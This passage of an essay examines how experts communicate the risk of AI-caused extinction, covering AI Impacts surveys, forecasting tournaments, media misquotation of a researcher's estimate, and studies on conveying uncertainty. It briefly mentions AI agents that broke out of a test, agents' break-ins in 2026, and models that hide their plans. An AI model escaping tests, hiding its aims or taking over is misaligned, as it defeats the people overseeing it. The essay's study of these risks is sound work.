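The FrameWorks Institute measured understanding in a pilot survey of 250 people, who answered questions about AI, read one of five short definitions and answered the questions again. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions, one of which called AI "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", made people focus less on AI as something conscious. Everyone read a definition, so part of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

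More importantly, the questionnaire treated the belief that AI is fully autonomous as a misconception. In 2022 few experts would have objected. By 2026, people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent disagreed partly about how autonomous AI systems can become. A definition of AI that mentions only patterns in data makes the tool view sound like fact. An expert who hopes to avoid controversy by teaching the basics first may therefore take a side before she discusses extinction risk.

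Experts who want to inform people still need to keep their attention, so if opening with extinction makes most listeners stop paying attention, an expert can reasonably start elsewhere. But the research supports starting elsewhere only for the general public. ControlAI, a small campaign group, has used the case for catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The Harvard audience, though self-selected, stayed for an hour on extinction and left more worried.

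### Tact or concealment

An expert who believes that jobs are the main problem can lead with jobs without seeming insincere. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy* quotes the view that people must see AI as something that affects their "material lives". Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, thinks the drive to put AI everywhere is giving technology companies new kinds of power. For people who hold this view, present harms are the main concern rather than a way to introduce another one.

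The harder case is an expert who gives the same speech but is deeply worried about extinction. In her defence, she can put a topic first without claiming it matters most. A doctor may deal with a patient's cough before she brings up the shadow on his X-ray, because he came about the cough and will listen better once she has taken it seriously. The expert may also care about jobs, and everything she says about them may be true. Measures prompted by one harm can also help with another. Trippenbach and colleagues think public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, which would also be useful against catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single cause called "the environment".

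The case against starting with visible harms is that listeners assume an expert will mention the worst thing she knows. If a specialist in AI safety talks for an hour about jobs, they will conclude that she isn't much worried about anything bigger, and they'll support measures that suit a problem of that size. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns may stall at age limits for chatbots. An office that tests whether chatbots encourage self-harm would have to learn quite different tests to detect a model that hides its plans. The people who marched for age limits would have little reason to demand those tests, because nobody told them why the tests mattered.

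A political objection also follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments give citizens reasons they can examine. Suppose the public supports a law limiting the size of AI training runs because people are worried about electricity bills, but its drafters wanted it to reduce the risk of extinction. Citizens would have examined the wrong reason. If electricity became cheap the next year, they could rightly ask for the law's repeal, and the drafters would have to reveal their real reason or invent another.

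An expert can begin with whatever her audience already cares about, provided that she also tells them about extinction in the same talk and doesn't play it down when somebody asks. Critics of this approach are right about talks that leave extinction out. She should be strictest about including it when she wants support for something that only extinction risk would justify. The best present harms to start with are those that are also evidence about the larger danger, such as agents that broke out of a test. Other harms may concern the public more, but an expert has less reason than a campaigner to choose harms for their popularity, because her listeners can easily find campaigners but not people who know the systems and will say what they fear. After hearing her fears, they will probably want to know how many of her colleagues agree.

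## What surveys and forecasting tournaments can support

Experts who publicly describe their colleagues' views mostly rely on one series of surveys. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. People on all sides quote the results, and often get them slightly wrong. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI puts the median view at about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if its development continues.

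The 10% figure is real, but AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so it includes disempowerment without any deaths. The question also didn't include Scher's condition that development continues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster, and warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

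### Four versions of one question

The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Nearly all of them also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

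| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

(The paper describes the first three percentages in the last column both as "at least" and as "greater than" 10%. With a median of 10%, no more than half of the people can have answered above 10%, so "at least" must be right for the second question.)

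The median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the first risk is part of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Some of the difference may be chance, and people also tend to find a specific story more believable than a general one. The rest is due to rounding. Hardly anyone answers 7%, so answers pile up at 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more passes one half.

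The average answer to the general question was only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first question. If anything, it should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that such machines will exist, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. But respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and people may assign less to disaster when they must also assign probabilities to the other outcomes.

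Wording affected the dates even more. Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For a similar-sounding question about every occupation, the date was 2116.

A separate study of college graduates found an even larger effect. When the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of the risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Grace doubts that AI researchers are so easily swayed. She argues that somebody who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the AI researchers mistyped a tiny number, but it doesn't show that they had a settled figure in mind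 before AI Impacts asked.

### One set of answers, two headlines

Suppose five researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe:

1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 62%

The median is 5%, and the mean is 16% (a total of 80 divided by five people). One newspaper could report that experts put the risk at 5% and another could report 16%, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. If the most worried researcher raised their estimate from 62% to 99%, the median would stay at 5% and the mean would rise to 23.4%.

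For the first question in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean, as quoted by Kestin and Soares, was 16.2%. The median better describes a typical researcher's view, but the mean is more useful to a minister who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because she can't ignore the very worried ones. Reporters confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls 5% the "mean prediction", which makes the average answer look about a third of its true size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the mean for the 100-year question, 14.4%, but calls it "extinction risk", which leaves out disempowerment.

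AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the first question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. A speaker can truthfully say either that the typical researcher's estimate doubled in a year or that the average rose by about two percentage points.

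The five invented answers show how this can happen. If the researcher in the middle changes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles but the mean only rises from 16% to 17%. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents across the three extinction questions gave at least 10%, compared with just under 47% in 2023 when the answers are combined in the same way. Most of the jump in the median came from this rise of four or five percentage points. Worry probably did increase, but by far less than a doubling suggests.

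The public learns more from the spread of answers than from either average. Hanania gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

### Who answered

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. If 47% of the participants put the risk at 10% or more, they make up about 7% of everyone contacted. Nobody knows what the 85% who didn't take part think, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, but that doesn't make the results informative, so trusting this one requires other evidence.

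Grace makes a fairly strong case that the survey didn't mainly attract people worried about extinction. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and most respondents could earn $50, so people had a reason to take part even if they didn't care about extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which suggests that the extinction questions didn't drive many sceptics away. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners who rushed to fill in the form can't have produced the figure.

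Some bias remains. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. These two biases are small and shift the results in different directions. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and only a tenth of the recipients replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. The answers were also collected before any of the models and break-ins that made news in 2026.

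Still, this is much better evidence about researchers in general than a collection of interviews. After Coxon resigned, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them put the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's warning that the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and many worked on safety. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many.

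A smaller poll had similar results to the surveys. Cybernews, a technology site, questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. With so few people, that share could easily be ten points too high or too low. Grace and colleagues, however, cite a 2019 survey in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was only 2%.

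Speakers can also mislead by choosing which question to quote, so an alarmed expert and a relaxed one could each give an accurate but very one-sided summary of the same survey. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought that people's concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of the research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents also disagreed about speed, with 35% saying slower progress would make them most optimistic and 39% saying faster progress would.

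An expert could more fairly say, "In a survey at the end of 2024, about half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe us out or permanently take away our control of the future. Most of those invited didn't answer." This takes fifteen seconds to say. "The experts think there's a 10% chance we all die" is shorter but misstates the event, because the 10% also covers permanently losing control of the future.

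### The persuasion tournament

AI researchers know AI, but few have practised forecasting. In its 2022 persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
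| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The intervals show how uncertain each group's median is, given how few people were in it. There were 88 superforecasters but only 15 general existential risk experts. The AI experts' 3% is compatible with the higher figures from AI Impacts, because the question they answered had a deadline and left out disempowerment.

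The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and other groups differ by much more. In the study from which Lohn took his two estimates, a concerned group put the risk at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a factor of 250. A speaker who quotes either group as "the experts" leaves out the other group's estimate.

### How forecasts are scored

Tetlock's tournaments use the Brier score, named after a meteorologist. For a yes-or-no question it is

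(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Greta gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Henry gives 60%. If it rains, Greta scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and Henry scores 0.16. If it stays dry, Greta scores 0.64 and Henry 0.36. One day says little about who is better, but the averages over a few hundred days say a lot.

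The square gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Greta believes the chance is 30% and reports *q*, the score she should expect is

(*q* − 0.3)² + 0.21

This is lowest when *q* is 0.3, so she can't gain by exaggerating or by playing it safe. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather, which no choice of *q* can remove.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another at 0.1%. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.000001, and the sceptic wins with the lower score. A third person who had said 0% would beat them both. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. The only outcome anyone can observe therefore favours the lowest forecast, even if the true risk was 50% and people were lucky. If a listener trusted the two experts equally in 2026, survival should move her only to about 53 to 47 in favour of the sceptic.

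Disempowerment would at least leave people alive to do the scoring, though they might have other things to worry about.

### Nearer questions

Nobody can score the forecasts that matter most, but a listener can look at how the same people did on questions that resolved sooner, such as how fast AI would improve. Suppose the superforecasters had put the probability of superintelligence ten times too low. If everything else stayed the same, correcting that error would raise their total from 0.38% to 3.8%, close to the specialists' figure. But they could have misjudged how fast AI would improve and still have been right about the later steps, or even too pessimistic about them.

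AI researchers have a mixed record on the speed of progress. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio gives 2042 as the date in the 2024 survey. When a group's estimate keeps moving in one direction, its earlier estimates were probably wrong in a way that better forecasters would have anticipated. But Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey had later expected dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, so researchers haven't always underestimated the speed of progress.

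FRI now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions experts and checks their forecasts as outcomes become known. It also questions superforecasters and the public. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, calls FRI's polling the best attempt it knows of to forecast AI. In spring 2026 FRI asked about the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. This is more useful than asking about extinction because survivors could check the forecasts.

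For some questions with no obvious way to decide the answer, the panel predicts what its own members will say later. The results are easy to misreport, as FRI itself did. It asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which FRI first presented as the probability of rapid progress. FRI changed the wording after a critic objected, as comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Forecasters score well on this question by predicting what other experts will think, and those experts could all be wrong.

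The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), Tetlock's project with AI forecasters, forecasts disasters whose losses people could count, up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. AI systems can answer many questions, so they can soon build a track record on the smaller losses. According to Harford, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, compared with less than 5% for one caused by AI. These figures shouldn't count as an independent opinion, because AI systems learn from what people write, including about p(doom).

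AIRO's record will be most useful if disasters start to happen more often than it forecasts, because that would be a reason to worry about all its figures. A good record would be less useful, because if worried and unworried people expect much the same over the next few years, AIRO could forecast those years perfectly without showing which group is right about 2050.

### When the experts split

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with numbers like these. People can usually trust a consensus, but AI researchers don't have one.

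One option is to look for experts who have been right before. This works for weather and fairly well for politics, but nobody has a track record on extinction. Past predictions can still rule out individual experts. A layperson can look up what an expert said three years ago that today's models would be unable to do, or would already have done, and see whether the expert admits any mistakes. This tests honesty and short-range forecasting skill, but it can't show who understands superintelligence, which nobody has ever observed.

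Laypeople can judge the arguments for themselves more than experts sometimes assume. They can ask whether an expert's overall estimate follows from the steps in his argument, whether he can state the other side's best point, and what would change his estimate. An expert who can't name anything that would change it deserves less trust, whichever side he is on. But these questions mostly help laypeople reject bad arguments. Specialists and good forecasters still disagree about the arguments that remain, so a layperson who feels certain after a weekend of reading has probably been swayed by a persuasive author.

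That leaves relevant knowledge, but it is hard to decide whose knowledge is relevant. Field linked scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety, though people may study AI safety because they are already worried. AI Impacts found a weaker pattern, in which people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than people who hadn't. Machine learning researchers' knowledge of how companies train models is relevant, and so is superforecasters' knowledge of how often dramatic predictions come true, but the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight.

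Counting how many of the best-informed people hold a view doesn't work well either, because they talk to one another. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes the most alarmed voices as a small world. Two of the three people it quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Their warnings may both be right, but a listener shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. The same caution applies to superforecasters who have spent years in the same tournaments.

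Outsiders can't always check what the best-informed people know. In November 2026 METR published what four of its researchers had found during eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra also called for much more concrete evidence. Laypeople can't rely on other specialists to find the mistakes if those specialists can't see the data.

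She may not need to decide whom to believe. By the earlier arithmetic, a policy that costs each person $1,000 and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.1%. Every group's median in this section reaches that, including the superforecasters' 0.38%, though the sceptical group's 0.1% only just does. This arithmetic favours the policy, since some of the risk before 2100 falls on people who aren't born yet. The $50,000 policy is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 5%. The AI Impacts median for 2024 is above that and all the tournament medians are below it, so for this policy she does have to decide whom to believe. She should first check what each number refers to, because the 10% from AI Impacts includes futures in which nobody dies.

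## What listeners take from numbers, ranges and disagreement

Most people who heard of Hubinger's "above 10%" depended on journalists to report who said it, what deadline he gave and which systems he meant. Without those details, they couldn't check what the number referred to.

### What news reports kept of Hubinger's statement

Hubinger gave his estimate in one post and commented on current models in another. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* embedded both posts, so its readers could see his own words. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted the first post accurately but left out the second.

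Other journalists mixed up Hubinger's and Coxon's claims. Chen (2026) named the right speaker and deadline in the article, but the headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, later wrote that Coxon was convinced of a 10% chance within ten years, although he had given no figure. Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030 even though she had quoted Hubinger's post word for word. If Hubinger's risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the risk she reported up to 2030 would be more than double his estimate for that period.

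Axios published three versions of the claim. One article, on 9 September, said three researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Another reported a "non-zero chance" in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a one-in-a-billion chance. A third gave the correct number and deadline.

The headline of Maxwell's (2026) article, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate. The article kept the remark about present models but added that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger hadn't said. The addition turns his overall estimate into a conditional one, and a reader who expects good safeguards could reasonably conclude that the real risk is much lower.

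Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was unusually careful about whose opinion it was reporting, noting that Anthropic had not officially assigned a probability to extinction. But it also put quotation marks around a sentence it had assembled from two of Hubinger's. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* gave the probability in the article but not in the headline, which described companies as knowing that AI "could kill all humans within next decade".

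| Part of the statement | Hubinger's version | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | survived almost everywhere |
| Probability | more than 10% | usually survived in articles; some headlines had "10%" or no figure |
| Deadline | within the next decade | usually survived; sometimes became "by 2030" or "this decade" |
| Speaker | Hubinger, giving a personal view | usually survived; sometimes became Coxon or Anthropic itself |
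| Systems | a future superintelligence, not present models | often lost |

These articles are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each error was. They suggest that a qualification is easier to lose when the speaker puts it in a separate post. Gaydio, a British radio station, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* both kept the remark about present models, which took only a few words.

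Losing it matters because many people think of the AI they already use. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the writer's mother texted her to ask why a researcher would say such a thing, and that many users couldn't imagine a "chatbot killing us".

### What people hear in "very unlikely"

Readers interpret probability words very differently, which is a problem for experts who may choose a word to avoid a misquoted number. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested this with the panel's terms. They had 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the intended probability, plus the lowest and highest values they thought could have been intended.

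One group saw only the sentences, while another could also open the panel's official table of terms and probabilities at any time. The researchers counted a reading as correct if the participant's whole range fell inside the official one, and as wrong if it fell entirely outside.

| Term and official meaning | Correct, no table | Correct, with table | Wrong, no table | Wrong, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
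| Very likely (above 90%) | 3% | 6% | 32% | 27% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 8% | 16% | 19% | 13% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 5% | 8% | 51% | 52% |

The remaining readings overlapped with the official range. The test for a correct reading is strict, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail. But about half the participants thought that even the lowest probability the authors could have meant by "very unlikely" was above 10%. If a panel called extinction "very unlikely" in the official sense, many readers would infer a bigger risk than the 10% that caused such alarm in September.

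Some of the sentences were awkward, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Such double negatives could have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

A much larger study makes it less likely that confusion or an odd sample fully explains this result. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated small risks and underestimated large ones.

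In all the samples, printing the range beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' interpretations closer to the official ranges, made them vary less, and helped people distinguish between the terms. A table that readers have to look up seems to help much less. Budescu would also redraw the boundaries to match ordinary usage. In Australian and British samples, boundaries based on how Americans use the words matched readers' interpretations only about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the panel's own.

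What a word means also depends on the subject. According to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, people on average took a "rare" medical outcome to mean a risk of about 10%. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of the 19 forecasters meant a chance of 50% or less when they called an avalanche "likely", and one meant an avalanche on 8 slopes in 100. The study suggests that some forecasters may consider a 10% chance of an avalanche high.

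A patient might call an outcome with a 10% chance rare, while an avalanche forecaster might call the same chance high because someone could die. Extinction is far worse than an avalanche, so an AI researcher who calls it "likely" could mean 60% or 10%. Her listeners can't tell which unless she gives the number.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

Experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they fear people will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

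In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a caveat that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". Higher scores mean more uncertainty or more trust.

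| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but didn't significantly reduce trust in it or in the writers. The caveat reduced trust in both. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while a caveat lowered it by 0.55. A range barely affected trust in the source, but a caveat lowered it by 0.21.

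One of the experiments used immigration figures, which are politically sensitive. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw a range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" made no significant difference, so an expert can't count on that word to convey uncertainty.

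Even a very wide range did little harm to trust if it came with a central estimate. When an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, readers trusted the number about as much as they did without the range. When the article gave only the range, trust fell. This suggests that people would trust "10%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%" more than "somewhere between 1% and 50%".

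Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test during the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, and only by 0.12 points.

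A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to extinction risk because it included a forecast. Some participants read how many people were dying of Covid-19 each day, and others read how many would probably die each day in the coming week. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. People found the forecast less certain than the current figure when they saw no caveat, but they trusted it about as much. Again, the caveat reduced trust in the number but the range didn't, and neither affected trust in the source.

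But people who saw the range rated the figures as no less certain than people who saw none did. They may have trusted the forecast because they barely noticed how wide the range was. In an earlier experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the range around the unemployment figure made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought it was. An expert who gives a range may therefore protect her reputation without making listeners aware of how little she knows.

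Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies of environmental health risks in which a range made the source seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of people, but dishonest or incompetent to 8% to 20%. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

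None of these experiments was about AI, and results from climate, health and official statistics may not carry over to extinction. Readers know that people can count the unemployed and hospital patients, and the ranges mostly reflected limited data or known variation. An expert's uncertainty about superintelligence is mainly about the quality of her evidence, which Kerr and colleagues call indirect uncertainty and didn't test in their experiments. The sources in the experiments were also civil servants or unnamed officials, whereas Hubinger works for a company that sells AI.

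How much a caveat should lower trust in a number depends on how accurate the number is. A vague caveat that makes people distrust an unemployment figure accurate to within 5% misleads them. But if an expert's 10% is largely a guess, people should trust it less after she tells them so. The earlier wording, "My guess is 10%, and nobody knows how to calculate it", will probably lower trust in the number, as it should. That would be a problem only if listeners also concluded that the speaker was incompetent, and in these experiments caveats had little or no detectable effect on trust in the source.

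### When experts contradict each other

A range usually comes from one source, while the public hears about AI extinction from several experts who contradict one another. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice distinguish four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in what scientists know, imprecise measurements, disagreement among experts, and the fact that science is never final. In the experiments they reviewed, telling people about imprecise measurements, for example with a range, tended to have positive effects or none, while telling them about disagreement tended to reduce things like trust and belief in the claim.

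In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people would rather hear from two sources who agree on a vague estimate than from two who give precise but conflicting ones, even if both pairs leave them equally unsure. This suggests that listeners would take an AI extinction risk of "between 0.1% and 25%" from a single panel more calmly than 0.1% from one expert and 25% from another. But the panel's range would hide an important disagreement if its members were split into two groups who each thought the other was badly wrong.

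Playing down disagreement about AI extinction would be a mistake, even though these findings could be read as a reason to do it, because the disagreement is real and easy to find. A viewer who hears a speaker say that experts agree, and then hears LeCun disagree, has good reason to distrust the first speaker. It is also reasonable for listeners to trust each number somewhat less when specialists can't agree on it.

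Disagreement does more harm when listeners can't tell how many people hold each view. Mother Jones quoted Christiano, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. It then explained that this date was unusually early even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think extreme risks are more likely a few years away. Readers learned both how worried he was and how unusual his timing was, which they couldn't have learned from a statement that experts disagree.

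### An asteroid whose odds rose and then collapsed

Experts who publish a probability also have to explain why it changes. Astronomers had to do this in early 2025 with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their argument about extinction risk as a case where calculation works. A telescope in Chile had spotted it in December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032.

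NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% in late January 2025, peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was down to 0.004% by 24 February. The astronomers hadn't made a mistake, but to someone who saw only the headlines, this could look like a growing danger followed by an embarrassing retraction.

Astronomers start with a few observations, so they know an asteroid's future path only roughly. Suppose that on the day of the close approach it could be anywhere along a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with every position equally likely. If Earth lies on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations might shorten the line to 32 Earth widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If a few more observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to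 almost zero.

The European Space Agency explained this while the probability was still rising, and told the public that it would most likely fall to zero. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 out of 10 on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to describe such dangers to the public. The definition of that level includes a similar warning that new observations will most likely bring the object back to level 0. Astronomers could also point to Apophis, an asteroid whose chance of hitting Earth reached 2.7% in 2004 before they ruled out an impact.

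Astronomers could expect their 3% estimate to fall without having any reason to lower it in advance. A 3% chance means that new observations will eventually lower the estimate to zero in 97 cases out of 100 and raise it to 100% in the other three, so the average outcome is still 3%.

Laypeople may not have understood the astronomers' explanation, but it was well timed, so anyone who wondered why the number had changed could find a reason. AI experts are in a weaker position. The astronomers were estimating the chance of one event on one date with a public method, and they knew telescopes would soon give them the missing data. Robins raised his p(doom) mainly because he had rejected his old method. AI experts also can't promise that their estimates will settle near zero or 100% before it is too late to act.

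The expert can still do as was done with the asteroid and tell people beforehand that her number will probably change, and roughly why. A later revision will then look less like an admission that she was wrong. She should also say whether a change came from new evidence about AI or from a new way of thinking about the same evidence, because the asteroid estimate changed in response to new evidence.

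### What polls can show about public belief

Pollsters were asking Americans about extinction from AI long before September 2026. Their questions sound similar but measure different things.

| Pollster | Date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | 2015 | How worried are you that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
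| Monmouth University | January 2023 | the same | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov | April 2023 | How concerned are you about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | Could AI threaten the future of humanity? | 61% agreed |
| YouGov | mid-2025 | the same as in April 2023 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

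Over a five-month period in 2023, the share of Americans who were worried was 46%, 55% or 61%, depending on the pollster. Different samples or real changes in opinion may explain some of the variation, but the wording probably matters too. It is easier to agree that AI *could threaten* humanity than to be concerned that it *will end* humanity. YouGov asked the same question in 2023 and 2025, so its two results are more comparable. They show no rise in concern, despite rapid progress in AI.

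None of these questions is about how likely extinction is. A person can be very concerned about a 1% chance, as most parents would be if it applied to their child, and another can think extinction probable but too distant to worry about. So a politician can't cite the 46% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone. Asking for a probability might not solve this, because answers in the earlier study of college graduates depended heavily on the format of the question.

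Coxon's post had 164.8 million views when Tom's Guide wrote about it, but view counts don't measure belief either. All the polls in the table predate his post, so a pollster would have to repeat one of their questions word for word to find out whether it changed many minds. Even then, a rise since 2025 could be due to AI agents' break-ins in summer 2026 rather than to anything Coxon or Hubinger wrote. A poll from August 2026 with the same wording would be a much better baseline than one from 2025.

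## What honesty requires of experts who have a stake

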